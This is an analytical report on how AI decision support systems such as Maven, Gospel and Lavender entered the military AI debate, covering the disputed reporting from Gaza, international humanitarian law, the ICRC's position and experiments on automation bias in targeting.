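# AI decision support systems in the military AI debate since the 2023 REAIM summit

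## What are AI decision support systems, and how did they enter the debate?

An AI decision support system (AI DSS) is software that uses machine learning to analyse data and offer assessments or recommendations, but leaves any action to a person. Armed forces use such software for logistics, maintenance and wargaming, but most of the controversy concerns its use in choosing what to attack. For about a decade, governments that discussed artificial intelligence in war talked mostly about autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Decision support moved up the agenda after journalists reported, in November 2023 and April 2024, that Israel was using systems called Gospel and Lavender to propose targets in Gaza. A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which issue non-binding texts, had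 already begun in The Hague in February 2023.

At the 2023 REAIM summit, Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, distinguished decision-support systems from decision-making systems. According to *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023), she said that a decision-making system can use force based on its own output, because its software is connected to the weapon or platform that would make the attack, while a decision-support system needs a person to act on its output. Her distinction depends on what the equipment can do, so a weapon with that connection counts as a decision-making system even when a human operator supervises it.

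*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts more weight on how a military sets the system up. Its example is the American Patriot air defence missile. In manual mode the operator decides whether to engage a detected target, whereas in "auto-fire" mode the system engages the target without waiting for the operator. Klonowska's test would class the Patriot as a decision-making system in both modes, but for Blanchard and Bruun the same hardware can change category with its settings. Anyone drafting a rule would have to choose between these readings. Some experimental programmes also blur the distinction by linking recommendation software to fire-control systems, so that the software can cue a weapon automatically for its user.

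### One target, from sensor to strike

The targeting cycle is the sequence in which a military finds, identifies, vets, approves, attacks and assesses targets. Military doctrines divide it differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back to earlier ones.

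Suppose an armed group keeps a truck-mounted rocket launcher near a town. In the first phase, a commander decides that the rocket fire must stop. Software contributes little to this decision, and Blanchard and Bruun consider meaningful AI support for setting such goals more an aspiration than a reality.

AI DSS are used mostly in the second phase, when there is more drone video, satellite imagery and intercepted calls than any staff can review by hand. For example, an object-recognition model marks a shape in one video frame as a probable launcher. Another program matches the location with intercepted calls and past movements, and a third places the suspected launcher on a ranked list, perhaps with a proposed munition and an estimate of the damage to nearby houses. Analysts then check the evidence, a legal adviser may comment, and a commander approves the target, rejects it or asks for more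 information.

During the mission, tracking software follows the truck and alerts the crew when the truck reaches a given place. The crew attacks, and another model then compares images from before and after the strike to assess whether the launcher is out of action.

In this example, an autonomous weapon would be used only in the third phase. The crew would launch a munition that carries a stored profile of that type of launcher, and the munition would search for a match and strike it. People would still have made decisions, but in advance and about a type of object. The decision support software, by contrast, influences what people believe about this particular truck, from the first video frame to the damage assessment.

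The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017, initially to analyse drone video from the Middle East, which amounted to more than four million hours by 2019. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review from the University of Southern Denmark, describes Maven's current interface, which merges many data feeds on one screen and puts yellow boxes around potential targets and blue boxes around no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that American forces had relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Moore added that the system helped to find targets, and that people double-checked its recommendations and made the decisions to strike.

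Those decisions are also where the law bites. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, contains three rules that govern any attack, and the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. In the example, someone has to be satisfied that the truck carries rockets and not water.
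- **Proportionality.** Even a lawful target is off limits if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The families in the houses next to the truck count here, and so does the military value of destroying one launcher.
- **Precautions.** Those who plan an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, for instance by waiting until the truck leaves town, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

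An AI DSS can supply facts and estimates for each of these judgements, but they may be wrong. If the software misses the families in the houses, the commander will underestimate the harm to civilians. Blanchard and Bruun note that states agree people remain responsible for the judgement either way.

### What machine learning changed

Militaries used decision support systems long before they used machine learning. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date the first such systems to the 1970s, when developers wrote intricate decision trees by hand and gradually added expert knowledge to them. These systems follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range by applying a simple formula to variables such as fuel and speed. An officer can check the result by repeating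 the calculation.

A learned model has no such formula for an officer to check. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters until its outputs fit a large set of examples. One example of such a model is the US National Security Agency's Skynet programme, which became public through leaked documents in 2015. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that it reportedly processed records from Pakistan's mobile phone network and scored people on how closely their travel and contacts resembled those of couriers for terrorist organisations. No law connects a pattern of phone calls to membership of an armed group in the way that physics connects fuel and speed to an aircraft's range. The score is a statistical inference from resemblance, and the steps that produced it may be hard to reconstruct. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that such scores were probably only one part of how the United States identified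 targets.

Outsiders often find it difficult to tell which kind of software a military has. Ukrainian gunners, for example, use an application called Kropyva. Scouts enter a target's coordinates, and the application automatically sends them to the nearest artillery battery. Journalists tend to group Kropyva and similar tools with AI, while some experts call them traditional software. The difference matters for the debate because worries about opaque inference do not apply to a program that passes on coordinates and computes ballistics.

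For learned systems, it matters whether the software describes a situation or recommends an action. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish systems that indicate relevant information, predict events such as troop movements, or recommend a course of action or nominate targets; one product may do all of these. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales who spoke alongside Klonowska in The Hague, argued that current AI is much better at describing situations than at recommending actions. Software that detects objects in satellite images passes its results to people later in the process, who can catch errors. When a machine selects actions, people have much less chance to do so.

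Wood and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They argue that software that processes intelligence takes over analytical work, while software that nominates targets may let people offload the decision about who lives and who dies. They concede that both kinds can make the same mistake and be equally inaccurate. Descriptive tools can also affect targeting decisions. If one filters out the sign that a building is a clinic, people later in the process have no reason to ask whether it is one, and a system that only sorts potential targets by priority still influences which ones its user sees.

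This is partly why the word "support" is disputed. Nadibaidze and colleagues object that "support", "aid" and "assist" presuppose that the software strengthens human decision-making, when in many cases it appears to weaken it. They keep "support" because it is the common term, without assuming that the systems provide it. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for IHL, takes a more neutral position. It says that the tools do not "make" decisions but directly and often significantly influence the people who do.

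Defenders of the software reasonably argue that modern sensors produce more data than analysts can read, and that a system that maps civilian infrastructure or improves damage estimates could spare lives. The head of the US agency that helps to run Maven has claimed that its models match or exceed human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but that claim covers only one step in the cycle. "Support" is best read as a description of what the designers intended. To show that the software does support decisions, a military would have to compare the targets that its staff approve with and without it, under the same time pressure, and count the errors.

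### How the debate widened

Machine learning had little to do with why diplomats focused on autonomous weapons. In the early 2010s, the pressing concerns were the use of drones for targeted killing and the prospect that new technology would remove their human operators. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots* in 2012 and launched the Stop Killer Robots campaign the following year. A 2013 report by the UN expert on extrajudicial executions spurred governments to act; it focused on robotics and seldom mentioned AI. Informal UN talks began in 2014. In 2016, states created the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

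The group's mandate limited its discussions to "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", whatever technology makes the weapons autonomous. A landmine with no AI arguably falls within that mandate, while a machine-learning system that produces a list of names for an officer does not. Mei Ching Liu, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argued in June 2024 that the image of the killer robot had once helped mobilise governments but had come to distort the wider debate. As evidence, Liu cited observers who treated Lavender as an autonomous weapon, although it identifies potential targets and does not attack them.

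Decision support was in public view throughout these years. In 2018 Google employees protested their company's work on Maven, and Google did not renew the contract. After the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, representatives of the Israel Defense Forces called it the first AI war. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that they were referring to decision support. Press reports that year already mentioned Gospel by name. In December 2022 Aviv Kochavi, then Israel's chief of staff, said that the military's target division identified as many targets in a month as it previously had in a year.

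AI decision support systems came up at REAIM on 15 February 2023, when the Asser Institute organised a panel on decision support and human-machine interaction, one of the summit's 35 breakout sessions. One of the panel's guiding questions was why the debate should move beyond the "narrow scope of autonomous weapons". Klonowska said that decision-making systems had monopolised international discussion, and Neil Davison of the ICRC warned against reducing the human to a "rubber stamp". The day before the panel, Israeli media had quoted an officer on a system that took seconds, instead of hundreds of hours, to locate people from a list.

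Specialists had identified the problem but treated it with little urgency. Stewart and Hinds (2023) asked in *Algorithms of war*, a 24 October post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, what would happen if software like that behind online recommendations proposed plans of attack. They wrote that companies were apparently advertising this as "coming soon". But Israeli officers had spoken of using AI across an entire operation more than two years earlier.

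Five weeks later, on 30 November, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published their investigation of Gospel, which reportedly recommends buildings to attack. Their report on Lavender, which reportedly marks individuals as targets, followed on 3 April 2024. Nadibaidze and colleagues judge that these reports drew substantially more attention and scrutiny than anything published earlier about the Israeli systems.

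Longer studies appeared over the next year and a half, though the reports from Gaza cannot have prompted all of them. The ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a law institute, based theirs on two expert workshops. Blanchard and Bruun date it to March 2024, before the Lavender story. In presenting *Artificial intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making*, the ICRC described a decade of focus on autonomous weapons, followed by growing awareness that military AI was much broader. Anna Rosalie Greipl, who drafted the study, said in the Geneva Academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024), published on 13 May, that AI in decision support raised different legal and conceptual issues from autonomous weapons. The University of Southern Denmark's review came out in November 2024 and SIPRI's comparison in June 2025.

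This order of events suggests that the Gaza reports raised the priority of an existing concern. Blanchard and Bruun also point to reported uses in Ukraine and a growing general debate about safe AI, which probably contributed. By January 2026 the change among specialists was clear. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) listed target-recommending software beside lethal autonomous weapons as the main preoccupation of scholars and policymakers. They objected that both topics now crowded out a third, the use of AI to advise governments on whether to go to war. Institutions had moved more slowly, and in June 2025 Blanchard and Bruun could find no multilateral forum dedicated to regulating decision support.

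## What was reported about Gospel and Lavender, and what is disputed?

Most public knowledge of the Israeli systems comes from unnamed intelligence staff. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, the Gospel investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. The same outlets' Lavender investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relied on six intelligence officers with first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. In December 2024, the Washington Post published an investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. That month the New York Times published *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), which drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve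 or strike targets.

### Gospel and the target bank

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures to attack. *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the army's targeting directorate combines drone footage, intercepted communications, open-source material and records of how people move. The Post describes Gospel as an umbrella over hundreds of predictive algorithms. One of them searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging. A former officer said that the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. According to +972's sources, Gospel recommends tunnels, rocket launchers and the private homes of suspected militants as targets.

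Before the war, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it before it entered the "target bank", the army's stock of places and people to strike. One of +972's sources said that a person still looked at Gospel's targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". The IDF (2024) disagrees in a statement of June 2024, last updated in October 2026. It describes Gospel as a tool that suggests which objects an analyst should research. It says that the analyst must then examine the basis for the suggestion independently, and that an authorised officer must approve the result.

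The best-known figure for Gospel's speed comes from Kochavi, the former chief of staff, who told the Israeli outlet Ynet in 2023 that the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine generated 100 a day during the 11-day war of May 2021. Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase, but Kochavi's earlier comparison, that a month's output matched what used to take a year, implies a twelvefold one. The larger figure may describe wartime and the smaller one peacetime, but it is hard to treat either as a measurement without knowing what Kochavi counted as a target. The Post cites a lecture in which a commander from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said that data science had helped the army hit 450 of the roughly 1,500 targets it struck in that war.

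The army said that by 10 November 2023 it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, roughly 430 a day. In 2014 it struck at most 6,231 in 51 days, about 120 a day, and intelligence sources told +972 that the air force had run out of militarily valuable targets within three weeks. +972 suggested that Gospel was the reason the army did not run out again, and two people familiar with the operation told the Post that the army used AI to refill its target bank.

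But the 15,000 targets include some that analysts had found before the war, and many that hardly required machine learning. The army classed 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets as "power targets", a category that covers high-rises and public buildings. The Post also reports that the army announced Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets by 2 November, though "helped" could mean anything from finding a building to updating its coordinates.

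### Lavender and its threshold

Lavender ranks people. According to Abraham's sources, the army trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then used it to search for the same features in surveillance records on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People familiar with the system told the Post that a rating could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed address and phone number.

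In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers start with a few confirmed militants and a large population of unknown status, and the software estimates how closely each person resembles the confirmed cases. People can resemble militants for innocent reasons, and Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a name and nickname with an operative. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If so, the model was trained to treat some civilian patterns of communication as suspicious.

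Someone has to set a threshold before a rating makes anyone a target. If the army lowers it from 90 to 70, everyone rated between those values joins the list, although nothing about them has changed. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the list peaked at 37,000 people. That number is therefore the length of a list of potential targets under a broad definition, not a count of Hamas fighters or of people whom the army attacked.

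Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. B. spent about 20 seconds confirming that each target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. A separate estimate of civilian harm followed.

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, which ten people could complete in three working days. The Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, which would bring the total to between 1,850 and 185,000 hours. The Post puts the staff of the "target factory" at about 300 soldiers. If all of them had worked on nothing else, they could have given every name three minutes in a single day, but giving every name five hours would have taken them 77 eight-hour days. The staff could therefore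 have checked the whole list briefly, but could not have fully investigated every name at the speed commanders wanted.

### Where's Daddy? and the family home

Abraham was the first to report on Where's Daddy?, which tracks people whom officers have already listed. It uses those names and surveillance data that link each person to a family home. When a tracked person appears to enter the home, the software alerts a targeting officer, who marks the house for bombing. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on their own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed.

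This system's name is known from Abraham's sources, but Kingsley describes a similar method. Software compared a phone's location with its owner's address. If the two roughly matched, it flagged and recorded the owner's calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the calls to check whether they had found a wanted militant. This check was more substantial than any that Abraham's sources describe for junior targets.

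Both investigations found strikes based on outdated information. Kingsley reports that in November 2023, a strike aimed at a money changer came seven hours after the last check on his whereabouts. He had already left, and the strike killed two women. The IDF's statement on Gospel and Lavender does not discuss the Where's Daddy? system. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, which also published the Lavender story, the IDF "outright" rejected the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

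### What the 10 percent error rate measures

The reported error rate comes from a check done before Lavender came into wider use. Intelligence staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred people marked by the software and judged that Lavender had correctly marked about 90 percent of them. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them did not belong there.

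The 10 percent figure is the error rate among the people Lavender listed, not the chance that it would wrongly mark any given civilian. Suppose Gaza had roughly 40,000 militants and 2.26 million other residents. With 3,700 wrong listings, the average risk for those residents is about 0.16 percent, or one in 600. (The risk for adult men would be several times higher, since officers excluded women.) If Lavender had wrongly marked 10 percent of civilians, it would have listed 226,000 of them, and 85 percent of the list would have been wrong even if it had also found every militant. An officer deciding whether to approve a strike needs the error rate among listed people, because the person is already on the list.

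If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true error rate could plausibly lie between 7 and 14 percent, or 2,600 to 5,200 people. A more serious doubt is about what the reviewers counted as correct. Abraham describes the result in one place as accuracy about a person's affiliation with Hamas, and in another as accuracy about membership of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could be a correct answer under the first definition and an error under the second. The second definition is the one that matters legally, because the army's own procedures allow attacks on members of an organised armed group and on people who take a direct part in hostilities.

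The error rate also depends on the threshold for inclusion. If 10 percent of the people on a list of 20,000 were wrongly included, the list would contain 2,000 errors. If the army then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people who resembled militants less closely, 30 percent of them wrongly, the total would rise to 7,100 errors, or 19 percent of the longer list. A check of the original list would not reveal this increase. Checking names would also miss the mistake that B. considered the most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger.

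### The army's replies and the later reporting

The army disputes the central claims about Lavender, and the newspapers' later interviews bear on each of them.

| Abraham's report | Army's reply | Later reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender rates how likely a person is to be a militant. | Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The army uses no AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. | Three people told The Washington Post that Lavender produces such a score. Kingsley describes a database of suspects' phone numbers and addresses. |
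| For junior targets, officers checked only that the person was a man. | Analysts must examine every target independently, and a listing cannot be the sole basis for an attack. | Two people told The Washington Post that the army had cut a requirement for human-derived intelligence from two items to one. A soldier said that some troops used none. Three officers told Kingsley that some units accepted a listing alone. |
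| Officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. | Commanders weigh military advantage against civilian harm for each strike. | Kingsley found an order of 7 October 2023 that let officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike. |

Much of the army's reply describes what its directives require, while the witnesses describe what units did, so both accounts can be partly true. At least eight officers told Kingsley that verification varied from unit to unit, and some said they would confirm that someone was a militant only after hearing the person talk about a role in Hamas's military wing. The army told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone, but testimony to both newspapers contradicts that for some units early in the war.

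The army's denial that it uses predictive software is harder to accept. It told the Guardian that it had no system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. But Abraham obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", the commander said. The lecture concerned the 2021 war, and the commander stressed that people took the final decisions. The army has also changed how it describes Gospel. In November 2023 a spokesperson promoted automatic tools that "produce targets at a fast pace", but in the 2024 statement the army said that the tools cannot generate targets on their own.

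The Guardian's report adds little independent support because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, as Fortune (2024) noted. The American investigations provide stronger support, although some of the same insiders may have spoken to several outlets. In September 2026 the army also rejected the testimonies in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor. CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film features 24 military and intelligence insiders. This is more than in 2024, but Abraham was also behind the earlier reporting.

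Several of Abraham's sources defended the software, although insiders who talk to reporters may be unusually critical. One of them, B., trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. The accounts also conflict on timing. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but other sources dated the general approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war.

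RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems. Still, there is strong evidence that Lavender scored people and that some units dropped most checks in the first weeks. The evidence about how common the 20-second check was is much weaker. The figures of 37,000 people and 10 percent come from Abraham's sources, and the army has not published its own figure for either.

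### Did the software or the rules cause the harm?

Some of the strongest evidence points to the rules for approving strikes. The order that Kingsley uncovered took effect at 1 p.m. on 7 October, about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. It allowed mid-ranking officers to strike the lowest-ranking fighters and endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars with Hamas, the limit had rarely reached 10, and officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* highlights 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. According to Kingsley, all of them took place in October 2023.

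Kingsley's account of one family comes close to a controlled comparison. In 2014 the army bombed the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, after two phone calls to neighbours and a small warning projectile on the roof, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before striking a house that al-Najjar was visiting, and the strike killed al-Najjar and 20 relatives. The army's rules had changed between the two strikes, but it had known who al-Najjar was for years and did not need software to find out.

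Better software might have prevented only a small share of the civilian deaths. One officer Abraham interviewed gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If the army bombs 100 such houses and has the wrong man in 10 of them, it kills 1,010 civilians, including the ten misidentified men. With flawless identification, it would bomb 90 houses and kill 900 civilians, about a tenth fewer. A rule against striking when families were at home would prevent nearly all of the deaths.

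But the calculation takes the number of strikes as given, and the software affected that number. Permission to kill junior militants is of little use to an army that cannot identify them, and B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force had used up much of its vetted target list within days. Abraham, speaking to Democracy Now!, blamed the combination of the targeting systems and an "extremely permissive" bombing policy. B.'s testimony fits that view, because attacks became "really difficult" when the limit fell from 15 civilians to five, however many names the software supplied. Commanders later raised the limit again.

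Ben Daniel (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that Israel's leaders supplied the intent and AI the means, and that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. Ben Daniel also argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. As evidence, the article cites the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's later account of a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. The exchange shows that approved targets were scarce. However, Netanyahu reportedly answered that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. This suggests that heavy bombing might have gone ahead without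 the software, so the claim that AI was indispensable remains unproven.

Software also affected how the rules worked, because a limit of 20 civilians depends on an estimate of how many are in the building. Kingsley reports that officers routinely used a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and inferred from phone and Wi-Fi signals what share of residents had left each one. They assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. Power cuts made occupied areas look empty, and the model did not account for families crowding together in wartime. Starting in November 2023, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. In June 2025, +972 Magazine reported that the army was still declaring neighbourhoods clear of residents with an algorithm it knew was inaccurate.

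Most plausibly, the rules largely determined how many civilians each strike could kill, and the software helped the army carry out many more such strikes. The army told the Post that its tools have, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". But 11 officers involved in target selection told Kingsley that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead, so the army may not have the records to support its claim.

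## Does a person who approves a recommendation still make the decision?

In the harshest accounts of Lavender, a person still approved each target, though only after a 20-second check. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, argues that AI tools do not change the basic principle of Israeli practice, because only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. The ICRC agrees that a commander must decide, but holds that the commander must judge whether the particular attack is lawful, and that an approval alone does not show that anyone has made that judgment.

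### The ICRC's legal argument

Neil Davison, who warned of the "rubber stamp" at the 2023 REAIM summit, set out most of the argument there, according to Woodcock. With the ICRC's later additions, it has four steps:

1. An algorithm's output is only a technical proxy for a legal judgement. Software can detect that someone is carrying a weapon or that a shape matches a tank. Whether a soldier may attack that person or tank at that moment also depends on how the person behaves and whether civilians are nearby.
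2. IHL requires people to make the legal judgement. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for the answer.
3. Someone who attacks solely because the software recommended it has not made that judgement, because they have ignored other information that was reasonably available.
4. Judging takes time, so the duty to judge may limit how fast armed forces can use such systems.

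In 2023 Davison asked whether IHL "sets a speed limit". In a 2024 report on contemporary armed conflicts, the ICRC said that the people using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law, and that a person who relies on the output alone is only rubber-stamping it. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, restates this position and adds 16 preliminary recommendations. The ICRC is asking states for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, including a ban on those that target people. It does not want to ban AI decision support systems, for which it relies mainly on existing law and good practice.

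A limit on how quickly a person may approve recommendations is easy to dispute, because international humanitarian law requires only feasible precautions, and soldiers under rocket fire can check less than planners in a headquarters. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. On that view, a crew facing an imminent rocket launch has a better excuse than an officer who is short of time because commanders want a longer target list. Neither argument establishes a minimum review time, so a court would still have to ask what the officer could have checked.

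The ICRC says that before a system enters service, states should review its legality, taking account of how users tend to behave, and developers should test it in conditions that include civilians and enemy deception. The interface should let users challenge an output without giving them too much information. During operations, users should check each output against all other reasonably available intelligence, and commanders should practise "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down at certain points. Afterwards, reviewers should examine both the software and its users, and there should be a process for suspending a system that proves unreliable. The ICRC also rules out using these systems in nuclear command and control, or feeding their recommendations directly into weapons that attack people without further human intervention.

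Cross-checking is probably the most important of these safeguards, but it is easy to meet the requirement formally without checking effectively. The IDF already says that a listing in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for an attack. Two sources may also depend on the same data. If a militant has given his phone to his brother, a rating based on phone records and a location based on the same phone will agree, but both will point to the wrong man.

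### Why "meaningful human control" fits advice poorly

Diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control", which roughly means that people should be able to limit what a weapon attacks, where and when. That test is too easy for an AI DSS to pass. The officer has full control, because nothing happens without approval, but may have no independent view of the target.

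Klonowska told the REAIM panel that the phrase treats people as above the machine and judging independently of it, when in practice nobody can separate the person's influence on a decision from the machine's. The phrase also implies a yes-or-no answer, although an officer with five hours to study a recommendation will use the software differently from one with a single hour. Davison still valued the phrase as a link to legal and ethical duties. It may be adequate as a goal, but it is a poor test of whether a particular approval involved any judgement.

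Software may also make part of the choice before the commander sees anything. Suppose it screens 500 buildings and passes ten to a commander, who studies them carefully and approves three. The commander never learns that one of the other 490 would have served the same purpose with no families nearby. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this narrowing of options from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. It attributes the problem to institutions that value speed and apparent certainty over deliberation.

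Biased data can lead to bad recommendations, and a user who shares the bias may not notice. Davison gave the example of targeting men because they are of a certain age and carry weapons in a certain area, which is not a lawful basis for an attack. A model trained on such strikes would learn to recommend more of them, and an officer used to the same practice might see nothing wrong. The ICRC also points out that a model's training data may stop being representative soon after the fighting starts, because the parties to a conflict keep changing their behaviour to surprise each other.

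Proportionality judgements are especially hard to share with software. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces "quantification logics" in targeting from the Vietnam War to AI, and argues that over-reliance on computation may displace the qualitative reasoning that the rule demands. A program can estimate that a strike on a launcher will kill four civilians, but a person has to decide whether four deaths are excessive for the military advantage of destroying it that day. Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Dutch research organisation TNO similarly said on the REAIM panel that software may calculate safety or mission effectiveness, but value judgements should stay with the user. A number can displace judgement even without machine learning, as the limit of 20 civilians per strike in Gaza suggests.

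### What the experiments found

If critics are right about automation bias, people should defer to software even when it is wrong. In some experiments they do.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated a drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or ally symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online. In the laboratory, accuracy in those cases fell from 72 percent for first answers to 54 percent,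 and online it fell from 65 to 41 percent.

But the task gave people very little information. They could not look at the evidence again, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. They deferred less often when they were more confident. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that people trust a machine more than a colleague. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

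People seem to defer less when they can check the answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent among those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with a modest background, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most.

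*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In rounds where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials where the advice was right. For trials where it was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates rates of about 8 and 18 percent. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 percent in practice rounds, while the civilians scored 52 percent, barely above chance.

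Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of trials, and conclude that distrust was a more common error than excessive trust. The 44 percent figure is doubtful because they appear to have included trials where the AI agreed with the cadet, who then had no reason to switch. They had set out to count only trials where the advice contradicted the cadet. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four out of nine rounds, about 524 trials would be expected to include advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet, and the analysis uses 516.

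*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, provides better evidence of distrust. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when collateral damage would be high. Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, run with two colleagues, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, but more detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky found no automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

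The result counts against the assumption that soldiers will trust machines blindly. Participants approved recommendations from AI less often than those from human analysts, but this does not show that they reviewed either kind carefully. If extra detail makes officers more willing to approve recommendations, it may also make them more willing to approve wrong ones, unless it helps them spot the error.

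In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of a possible attacker and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels had no detectable effect in either direction, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes, although a small effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 81.

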